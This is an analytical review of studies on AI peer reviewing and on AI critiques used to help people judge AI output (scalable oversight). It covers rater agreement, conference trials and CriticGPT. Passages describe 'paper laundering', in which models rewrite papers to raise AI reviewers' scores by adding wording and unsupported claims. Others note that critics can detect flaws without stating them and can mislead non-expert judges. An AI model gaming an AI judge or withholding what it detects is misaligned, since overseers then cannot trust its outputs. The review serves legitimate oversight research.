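AC1 assumes that when nearly all the ratings are the same, raters are seldom guessing. With two categories, its estimate is

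chance agreement = 2 × 0.89 × 0.11 ≈ 0.20

AC1 = (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) ≈ 0.82

Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree, if one category is much more common than the other. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. If the scientists had rated only half the criticisms as correct, the same 85.8% agreement would have given 0.72 on both measures.

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 for this reason, but a high AC1 doesn't show that experts can recognise a false criticism. A rater who marked every criticism correct without reading it would agree with a scientist about 89% of the time, more often than the scientists agreed with each other. The AC1 would be about 0.88, and kappa would be zero.

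When one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it in only 36% of cases (72 / 201, counting each scientist in turn as the first), compared with 8% when the first scientist accepted it. So a rejection carried some information, but a second expert usually disagreed with it.

How good were the individual scientists at spotting false criticisms? The ratings alone can't settle this, because nobody independently established which criticisms were false. But if both scientists were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the ratings would fit any row of this table:

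| Criticisms that are really false | False ones that a scientist rejects | Sound ones that a scientist rejects | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 7% | 38% |
| 10% | 61% | 6% | 55% |
| 15% | 50% | 4% | 68% |

In the middle row, a scientist accepts about four in ten of the false criticisms, and nearly half of the criticisms the scientist rejects are sound. A developer who trained an AI critic on such ratings would penalize it for many sound criticisms. Asking a second expert about each rejected criticism would reduce this problem and add little work, because few criticisms are rejected. Finding the false criticisms that the first expert accepted would take much more work.

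The scientists agreed more about which AI criticisms were false than about which human ones were. Kappa for correctness was 0.47 on AI criticisms and 0.12 on human ones. Together with the raw agreement rates, these figures imply that when one scientist judged an AI criticism incorrect, the other agreed about 54% of the time, compared with about 20% for a human criticism. Perhaps AI reviewers made more definite claims, such as that a procedure was missing, which the scientists could check against the paper.

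Some criticisms would have been hard to check in the time available. The scientists spent an average of about seven minutes on each rating, including reading the papers, and most submissions came with code. One scientist wrote that three of Gemini's criticisms of a paper seemed reasonable, but acknowledged not being an expert in the analysis. In such cases, a rating of "correct" may mean little more than that the scientist found the criticism plausible.

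The scientists agreed less about significance. When both considered a criticism correct, they chose the same one of three significance levels 59.9% of the time (kappa 0.31, AC1 0.44). GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human came mainly from its significance ratings, on which experts disagreed most. Random disagreement should mostly average out over hundreds of ratings, but a shared preference for long criticisms, like the one in the padding trial, would not.

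### Recurring mistakes by AI reviewers

The scientists could also add comments. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the models' weaknesses into 16 categories, and the five largest categories contain nearly three quarters of the comments.

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Not knowing what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Harsh or unrealistic demands | 46 |
| Saying that something is missing when the paper includes it | 37 |
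| Repeating the other AI reviewers | 28 |
| Vague or long-winded criticism | 24 |

In the two largest categories, the criticism was often accurate but the model made too much of it. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not releasing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed the details were missing, but said that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. Claude objected that the main variables in an ecology paper explained only 5–36% of the variation in biodiversity. The scientist said 36% was impressive for ecology.

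Claude also criticised a study of brain disorders for relying on gene data from healthy donors. The scientist accepted the point but thought it unconstructive, because the authors had no realistic way to fix the problem.

A false claim that something is missing is easier to expose. Claude wrote that a paper on air pollution in China had failed to correct a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. Gemini reported that a paper on brain scanning didn't describe its imaging methods, apparently because the description had no heading. Kim and colleagues blame such mistakes on how the models summarise earlier material when they run out of room for it. They may be right, but they don't report testing this explanation, and the missing heading suggests another one.

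A judge who knows little about the subject could catch these mistakes by searching the paper. The same judge would have trouble with the complaint about particle physics, because every statement in it was true and only a specialist would know it didn't matter. Exaggerated criticisms could therefore be a bigger problem for scalable oversight than false ones.

In another 132 comments, the scientists praised the models, most often for checking statistics and methods (45) or reading the authors' code (28). When reviewing a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 used the code to show that an equation in the text didn't clearly match the published algorithm. The scientist was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long. The scientists chose what to comment on, so these counts don't measure how often the models made each mistake or did each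 thing well.

### How much the reviewers overlapped

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism. They distinguished a criticism from its target, the part of the paper it is about. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, they have chosen the same target but made different criticisms. Kim and colleagues used a language model to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms and adjusted the results for the model's estimated error rate.

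| Reviewers | Pairs that make the same criticism | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| A human and a model | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different models | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

All three percentages look low because they are shares of all possible pairs of criticisms. If two reviewers make the same five criticisms, only 5 of the 25 possible pairs match, or 20%. The models wrote about four criticisms each, so 20.9% means they often wrote much the same review.

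However, the table exaggerates the contrast with humans. Even two identical human reviews of about average length, with nine criticisms each, would match in only 9 of 81 pairs, or 11%. On 53 papers with three reviews of each kind, 76% of the AI criticisms had a counterpart in another model's review, while 55% of the human criticisms had one in another human's. This comparison understates the difference, because each human criticism had about 17 others it could match and each AI criticism had only about eight.

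The averages for the same 53 papers can also be used to check whether criticisms made by at least two reviewers were better than those made by only one.

| | Fully positive, if only one reviewer made it | Fully positive, if at least two did |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 34% | 51% |
| Three models | 58% | 59% |

Criticisms shared by human reviewers were better than the rest, perhaps because two people are unlikely to mention the same typo. The models' shared criticisms were no better than their others, though only about 160 AI criticisms had no counterpart, so a modest difference could have been missed. Still, a developer who kept only the criticisms that two models agreed on would have discarded about a quarter of the AI criticisms without noticeably raising the average quality.

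The next table shows how much of one human's review the other reviewers covered.

| Compared with | Same target | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One model | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three models together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

Together, three models discussed most of the parts of a paper that a human had criticised, but made fewer than half of the human's criticisms. If each model had independently made 27.1% of those criticisms, three would have covered 61% (1 − 0.729³) and two would have covered 47%. By this measure, the three models, all from different companies, covered about as much as two independent models would. Some of the shortfall could be because certain criticisms are hard for any reviewer to think of, which would limit a group of humans too.

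About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists rated 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the AI criticisms that did match, but they considered a smaller share of the unmatched ones highly significant. Scoring an AI critic by its similarity to human reviews will therefore penalise many correct criticisms.

Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate mixed groups of reviewers. Groups of three humans averaged 3.9 fully positive criticisms per paper that only one reviewer in the group had made. Replacing one human with a model left this figure unchanged and reduced the total number of criticisms from 25.8 to 21.4, so authors would have less to read. With three models and no humans, the figure fell to 1.8. This measure puts the models at a disadvantage because it excludes any good criticism that more than one reviewer made. If two or three reviewers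 made each shared criticism, three humans would produce roughly six to eight different fully positive criticisms per paper, and three models would produce four or five. The limit of five criticisms per AI review could explain part of that gap.

### Similar wording in AI reviews of ICLR papers

The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that AI systems should not write reviews yet, partly because they agree with each other too much. Baumann, Pei and colleagues studied reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with a score of 1 meaning that two lists pointed in exactly the same direction.

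One comparison covered the human reviews of 60 papers and new reviews of the same papers by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.811 for humans and 0.882 for AI. The models' reviews of different papers were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for humans. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%.

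Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that two reviews can sound alike and still make different criticisms. Both models followed the same prompt, which would make their reviews more alike. But the gap between human and AI reviews of the same paper grew when the researchers looked only at the weaknesses and questions, so the similarity isn't limited to standard phrases in the summaries. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that AI reviewers share opinions, because they compared the content of individual criticisms.

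The effect was much smaller among the reviews submitted to ICLR. Detection software flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated. The average similarity between flagged reviews of different papers was 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews. Reviewers presumably used various models and prompts, which may have made their AI reviews more diverse.

Baumann and colleagues also found that scores from human-written reviews predicted ICLR's decisions better than scores from AI-generated reviews. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected paper about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. They see this as a drawback of relying on similar models. But the area chairs read these reviews before deciding and may have given the human ones more weight. Most of the papers probably also had several human reviews and only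 one AI review, which would make the human average more reliable.

The study's last experiment tested whether authors could exploit the models' shared preferences. The researchers gave a language model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. The model could not run new experiments, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, the rewrites raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

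Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering". They found that most changes were stylistic, such as more frequent use of "robust" and "consistent", and that many of the more substantial additions were interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Human reviewers might also give a clearer paper a higher score, so some of the increase could be legitimate. Papers rewritten by GPT models also scored higher when Claude reviewed them, so a model that learns to write for one AI critic may also learn to score well with others. Adding more AI critics would then offer little protection.

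## Trials and surveys of AI reviewing at conferences

Several computer science conferences have tried AI reviewing on live submissions, where the reviews help decide which papers get in. AI help made reviews slightly longer, and most users liked it, but it had little detectable effect on decisions. Nobody independently checked whether the criticisms were correct, so these studies are better evidence of how people respond to AI critiques than of how accurate the critiques are.

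| Conference | What the AI did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Commented on human reviews | Randomly chosen reviews that got no comments |
| ICML 2026 | Helped reviewers understand papers and polish their reviews | Reviewers randomly assigned to a ban on AI |
| AAAI-26 | Wrote an extra review of every paper | Survey ratings of human reviews |
| STOC 2026 and ICML 2026 | Reviewed papers for their authors before submission | None |
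| NeurIPS 2026 | Assisted reviewers while they worked | Papers randomly assigned to unassisted review |

### AI comments on human reviews at ICLR

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes a trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system commented on reviews instead of papers. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews, and 18,946 of these received comments about an hour after each review was submitted. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

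The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. For example, if a reviewer called a paper unoriginal without explaining why, the system might prompt them to name the most similar earlier work. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted comments, and further calls to the same model merged the drafts, removed inaccurate or petty comments and formatted the rest. Four automatic tests checked that the comments made constructive suggestions, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and followed the right format. If the comments failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing, which happened for 829 reviews. Another 2,692 reviews needed no comments.

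None of the four tests checked whether a comment was true. The system did have instructions to point out a reviewer's mistake only when certain, and to quote the passage that showed it. As a result, it rarely pointed out mistakes, and nearly all its comments asked reviewers to add detail or make their requests clearer.

| | Selected for comments | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews revised | 26.6% | 9.4% |
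| Words added to the average review | 21 | 7 |
| Average length of authors' replies, in words | 855 | 807 |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The 26.6% covers only reviews that received comments. Since 9.4% of the other reviews changed too, roughly a third of the revisions might have happened anyway. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign that authors were more engaged, but the replies could also be longer because the reviews gave authors more work.

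To test whether the revised reviews were more informative, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, summarise this as an improvement in 89% of cases, but all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received. Most reviewers who got comments changed nothing, and fewer than 18% of all comments were adopted. The revised versions were also usually longer, and the padding trial at NeurIPS showed that useless extra text raises a review's score.

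Two revisions that Thakkar and colleagues reproduce show why a more specific review isn't necessarily more accurate. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Another reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method on only one kind of visual task. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. An editor might take such detailed questions as evidence that the reviewer had thought hard about the problem.

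The difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. Thakkar and colleagues split the papers into three equal groups, selecting none, half or all of each paper's reviews for comments. With about 3,850 papers in the first group and 7,700 in the other two combined, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The comments could have raised acceptance slightly, but a large effect is unlikely. This is unsurprising, because the system did not receive the reviewers' scores and was not supposed to raise new objections to the papers.

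### What ICLR reviewers thought of the comments

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the AI comments and interviewed nine of them. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, the reviewers rated the comments slightly relevant (4.51) and were slightly willing to use such a tool again (4.49). Their ratings for usefulness (4.24) and constructiveness (3.88) did not differ significantly from neutral.

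Several interviewees called the comments generic. One had asked for an additional experiment and explained why, and the system suggested asking the authors why they hadn't done it. Another said the comments weren't very useful but had added two or three sentences because of them, lengthening the review from about 200 words to 250. This would count as a successful revision in the trial. Reviewers who revised mostly described adding explanations or improving the wording, and one said the changes did not affect any decisions.

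In the survey, 57% of reviewers said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial. Chen and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, social media and flyers, and suspect this attracted unusually engaged reviewers. The trial also counted reviews, while the survey counted people, who may have revised only one of several reviews. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30, *p* = 0.037), but this was the only significant result among tests of many characteristics, so it could easily be due to chance.

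### Allowing or forbidding AI at ICML

Comments on a finished review may come too late to change the reviewer's mind. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, tested the effects of letting reviewers use AI from the start. At ICML 2026, some reviewers had to avoid AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work or suggest criticisms.

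In one comparison, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 papers to the strict policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. They accepted 27.0% of papers under the strict policy and 26.5% under the permissive one. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved that difference.

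A second comparison randomly assigned the policies to reviewers and covered 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. The two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. The area chairs' ratings of the reviews did not differ significantly either.

But many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the strict policy admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's weaknesses. Detection software flagged AI-generated text in 52% of a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 65% for people allowed to use AI.

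If the software is right, the ban changed the writing of about 13% of reviews. Averaging over all reviews would dilute any effect on the scores in those reviews about eightfold, so the effect could be as large as 0.55 points (0.071 / 0.128) and still fit the confidence interval. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using AI, which suggests a bigger difference in use. On those figures, the largest effect that fits the interval is about 0.10 points. Kim, Deng and colleagues argue that noncompliance can't fully explain the lack of effect, but the size of the effect it could hide depends on which measure of AI use is more accurate.

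The survey also gives a reason to distrust reviewers' own accounts of how AI helps. Of the reviewers who used AI, 76% said it had improved their reviews. Yet area chairs rated reviews under the permissive policy only slightly higher when papers were randomly assigned, and saw no significant difference when reviewers were randomly assigned. Kim, Deng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which reviewers' confidence and self-rated expertise did not correlate with the quality of their reviews, measured partly by whether the reviews made false claims.

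### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI-26 went further and made AI reviews a formal part of its process. Biswas and colleagues generated one review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, using the same staged system they tested on planted errors. This took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. Each AI review was labeled as such, gave no score or recommendation, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. Because every paper got an AI review, there was no control group for measuring whether these reviews affected decisions.

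The conference instead sent authors and committee members a voluntary survey. It collected 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review from −2 to 2. On average, they rated AI reviews better on six of nine criteria and worse on the other three. These are the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages:

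| Criterion | Difference in favour of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
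| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents therefore thought that AI reviews caught more errors than human reviews but also made more. Scientists who rated individual criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals also found AI reviewers wrong more often than the best human reviewers. But those scientists considered the AI criticisms more significant, whereas respondents at AAAI complained that AI reviews dwelt on minor issues. The instructions may explain this difference. The models the scientists rated could make only five criticisms, while the AAAI system compiled a detailed list of weaknesses. Many respondents found the AAAI system's reviews too long.

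The response rate was very low. Authors gave only 575 responses about AI reviews, which cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate more harshly than committee members, this imbalance would make AI reviews look better in the combined figures even if nobody preferred them. Biswas and colleagues also compared the groups separately and found that ratings of AI and human reviews differed more among authors.

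Authors may also have preferred the AI reviews at AAAI because those reviews could list a paper's faults but never recommend rejection. At NeurIPS, authors gave much lower ratings to reviews that recommended rejecting their papers, even when other people considered those reviews equally good. A fairer comparison would hide the human reviews' scores and recommendations from the people rating them.

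The committee's answers suggest that AI and human reviews caught different problems. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty and significance poorly.

Only 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. But if three committee members read each AI review, and each independently has a 13.8% chance of changing their mind, at least one would do so for 36% of papers (1 − 0.862³). The survey doesn't show whether these changes made the evaluations more accurate, and people may not notice every way a review has influenced them.

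### Knowing that a machine wrote the review

Respondents at AAAI knew which review was written by AI. That could have lowered their ratings if they distrusted AI, or raised them if they expected little and were pleasantly surprised. 56% did say the AI reviews exceeded their expectations.

In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski describe a 2024 experiment in which 73 people rated reviews written by humans, AI systems or both together. They told half of the raters that AI might be involved. Those raters gave an average score of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.7 from the others. This suggests that labels may have lowered the AAAI system's scores. But the raters who were told about the AI also had to guess which reviews it had written, which may have made them more critical. Only 39% of their guesses were correct. Livaudais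 and Iourovitski work for the company that makes one of the AI tools, and reviews by that tool and a human together received the highest scores.

More recent evidence suggests that raters can prefer AI reviews even when they don't know which ones are AI-written. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews did better in blind comparisons with reviews by well-paid experts, which editors and authors had judged unusually good. They also cite a study at a cardiology journal, where two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated them higher on five of seven criteria. But in a third comparison they cite, covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Hiding who wrote a review doesn't stop raters from favouring longer ones.

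### Helpful feedback that is partly wrong

Authors are well placed to check criticisms of their own papers. In November 2025 and January 2026, Google offered them feedback from its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) before the submission deadlines of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, and ICML. Reviewers never saw this feedback. Jayaram and colleagues, who built the tool, surveyed the authors afterwards.

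| | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found a theoretical problem that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% of the STOC respondents found the feedback helpful but did not consider it mostly grounded (92.7% + 44.2% − 100%). The equivalent minimum for ICML is 26%.

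The ICML figure for helpfulness is uncertain. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, report 869 survey responses, with only 73.3% calling the feedback very or mostly helpful. The 136 extra responses can't explain the gap, because even if all of them had been negative, the figure would have fallen only to about 76%. Using 73.3% lowers the minimum overlap at ICML to 9%, but helpfulness still scores higher than groundedness.

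An author can reasonably value feedback that is often wrong. One researcher at STOC said PAT had found a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm in time to fix it, and one such find could make up for many false alarms. Authors can also dismiss many of the false claims quickly because they know their own proofs. A judge in scalable oversight may not be able to tell the fatal bug from the false alarms, and could do worse with the feedback than without it. A high satisfaction rate among experts therefore doesn't show that a critic would help someone with less expertise.

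The last row of the table comes closest to measuring whether the criticisms were correct, since authors have little reason to invent faults in their own work, but it counts only successes. To estimate the tool's precision, the survey would have had to ask authors to mark each criticism as right or wrong. The respondents also chose both to use the tool and to answer the survey, and at ICML the responses covered at most about a fifth of the roughly 4,500 papers that PAT reviewed. Both conferences used a version based on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one that later found 26 of 29 documented errors in proofs and equations, so the current version may make fewer false claims.

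### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

A randomised experiment at NeurIPS 2026 avoids some of these problems. NeurIPS recruited reviewers who agreed to take part and used papers whose authors had also consented. For each paper, it randomly assigned the reviewer to one of three conditions:

1. The reviewer works without AI.
2. The reviewer can consult a language model on the reviewing website, with minimal guidance.
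3. The reviewer can consult the model with more structured guidance on how to use it.

Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

Because conditions are assigned separately for each paper, the same person may review one paper with AI and another without it. Researchers can then compare each reviewer's work across conditions, which reduces the effect of differences in reviewer skill. Comparing the second and third conditions could also show whether guidance matters. Detailed prompts greatly improved error detection when AI models reviewed papers alone, but nobody yet knows whether similar guidance helps a person working with a model.

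The experiment also records reviewers' full conversations with the model. Researchers could use these records to trace a criticism to the model and see whether the reviewer checked, changed or copied it. At ICLR, they could only compare the review before and after the comments.

Reviewers in the first condition might still use a chatbot privately, as many did at ICML despite the ban. That would make the conditions more alike and any effect harder to detect. Although the area chairs won't know which reviewers had help, they may rate longer reviews more highly. NeurIPS could find out whether AI makes reviewers more accurate by having independent experts check a sample of criticisms from each condition, but its announcement mentions only the area chairs' assessments, a survey and an analysis of the interactions.

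*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026) describes a separate survey that covers the factual accuracy and usefulness of AI reviews at a language processing conference. The answers will still be opinions, so respondents could mistake a plausible error for an accurate claim unless they check it against the paper.

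## Experiments in which people judge AI output with the help of critiques

AI critiques help people find more flaws, but there is less evidence that they help people reach the right verdict. In the two experiments that started this line of research, both at OpenAI, people mostly listed or rated flaws. The researchers also tested whether model critiques helped people choose the better of two answers, and found no significant improvement. Later experiments measured accuracy directly, and some deliberately gave people wrong advice. People with a single AI adviser often adopted its mistakes, while people who saw arguments for both sides tended to do better.

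### Finding flaws in summaries

In the 2022 experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked people to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of stories and articles. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. A model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote others as well as they could, and also wrote versions with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice. Half of the people looking for flaws also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

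People who were given critiques listed about 50% more flaws than people without them, and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. The deliberately flawed summaries provide the best evidence, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong with them and could check other people's criticisms.

| Deliberately flawed summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
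|---|---|---|
| People who found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, so people also listed more invalid ones. The figures imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 per summary (0.62 / 0.73 − 0.62) to about 0.39.

People also rated the model's summaries lower when they had critiques (4.9 out of 7, versus 5.6 without them). Nobody knew how good those summaries were, so the lower ratings may have been more accurate or just harsher. The model had to produce a criticism even when a summary was perfect, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look the same as a good critique of a poor one. They tested misleading summaries but not deliberately misleading critiques.

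Earlier in the project, the researchers had tried a more direct test, in which people chose the better of two summaries. The combined opinion of five people without critiques served as the right answer. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, but the improvement from model critiques was small enough to be noise. The standard was also imperfect, because someone who noticed a flaw thanks to a critique could have been marked wrong if all five people had overlooked it.

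### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A model might detect a problem without describing it in its critique. To look for this, Saunders and colleagues also trained their model to estimate how likely a summary was to contain a flaw, and compared two ways of choosing between a pair of summaries:

1. The model chose the summary that it considered less likely to be flawed.
2. The model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the criticisms were valid and how serious they were, and the summary with the less serious flaw won.

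The first method chose better summaries, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. This suggests the critiques left out something the model could detect. But the model might have relied on clues that are not flaws, such as the writing style of someone whose summaries were often poor. On simple addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better, perhaps because an automatic check rejected the invalid ones.

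The CriticGPT researchers trained similar detectors to recognise code with planted bugs. In the 10% of cases where their largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A developer could therefore use both methods, since each may catch problems that the other misses.

### CriticGPT and bugs in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* studied programs written by ChatGPT rather than summaries. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it during a review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which should have made the bugs harder for AI critics in particular to find.

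The researchers compared CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, with programmers from the same workforce. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the programmers did. The programmers made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

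A second test used natural bugs that human raters had already found in ChatGPT's code. These bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to find, but more typical of the mistakes models make.

On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a programmer's 63% of the time. The length of the critiques may have influenced raters, as it did in the padding trial at NeurIPS, although the instructions told them to favour concise critiques. In part of the training data, model critiques averaged about 310 tokens (words or parts of words) and human critiques about 126. Raters often disagreed about which critique was better overall, but agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug.

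### Trading missed bugs against false criticisms

CriticGPT's critiques contained more made-up problems and more trivial ones than the programmers' did, but fewer of both than ChatGPT's. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir-private" would also pass. CriticGPT's critique usefully pointed out this weakness. It also exaggerated by listing as a problem that the function could only read files, although the task had not asked for anything else.

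The researchers controlled the trade-off between missed bugs and false criticisms with a search procedure:

1. CriticGPT has to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and it writes four possible continuations.
2. A reward model, trained to predict how highly raters would score a critique, picks the best two.
3. CriticGPT adds another quotation and comment to each, and the process repeats until there are 28 candidate critiques.
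4. The system chooses the candidate with the highest value of

reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward-model score of 1.0, and a critique with five comments has a score of 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. If the bonus is 0.3, the longer one does, 1.9 to 1.6. A developer can therefore get more thorough critiques by raising the bonus, without retraining the critic, though they will also contain more false criticisms.

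The researchers did not know which setting would be best for the people using the critiques. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings at each setting, train a model on each set of ratings and compare the results, which was too expensive.

Combining CriticGPT with a person improved the trade-off between thoroughness and avoiding invented or trivial problems. Some programmers started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Their final critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented or trivial problems, and much more thorough than critiques by programmers working alone. But raters preferred them to the unaided programmers' critiques only 60% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the unaided programmers'.

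In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and checked the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison exaggerates the critic's effect on judgement, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. The second raters who saw critiques may also have believed some false criticisms.

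### Choosing the program that works

An appendix to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes a more direct test of accuracy, using problems like those in programming competitions, where automatic tests show whether a program works. Programmers saw two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. Giving them critiques of both programs made no significant difference to their accuracy.

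The critic may have been too weak. The researchers ran ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each hard problem, but they used only one critique of each program, which came from an early version of the critic without the search procedure. Current models are much better at programming, so the result is weak evidence about whether their critiques would help. But it does show why a gain in detection on one set of programs shouldn't be taken as a gain in accuracy on harder ones.

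A critique of the working program could also have led a programmer to reject it. The researchers recognise that invented bugs can lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, but they did not compare sound critiques with deliberately misleading ones.

### When people already know the AI's answer

A person who has seen an AI system's answer may look for reasons to believe it. Recchia and colleagues tested two ways of preventing this in experiments where people knew the AI was usually but not always right.

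Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew much about these subjects. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with an OpenAI chatbot and could change their answers. Half first read an argument by the model for each of the two answers. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

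Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, but copying the model's original answers would have scored 75%. People scored 73% if they had read both arguments and 69% if they had not, which was not a significant difference.

Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model, reducing their average shift towards its original answer from 1.60 to 1.07 in log-odds. Someone who began undecided would end up about 74% confident in that answer, instead of 83%. On questions the model got wrong, people who read both arguments were also significantly more accurate, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

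Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had noticed that the model contradicted itself or had pieced together the answer from what it told them. A more capable model might not contradict itself, so people may catch fewer mistakes this way.

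The second experiment gave people more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was right.
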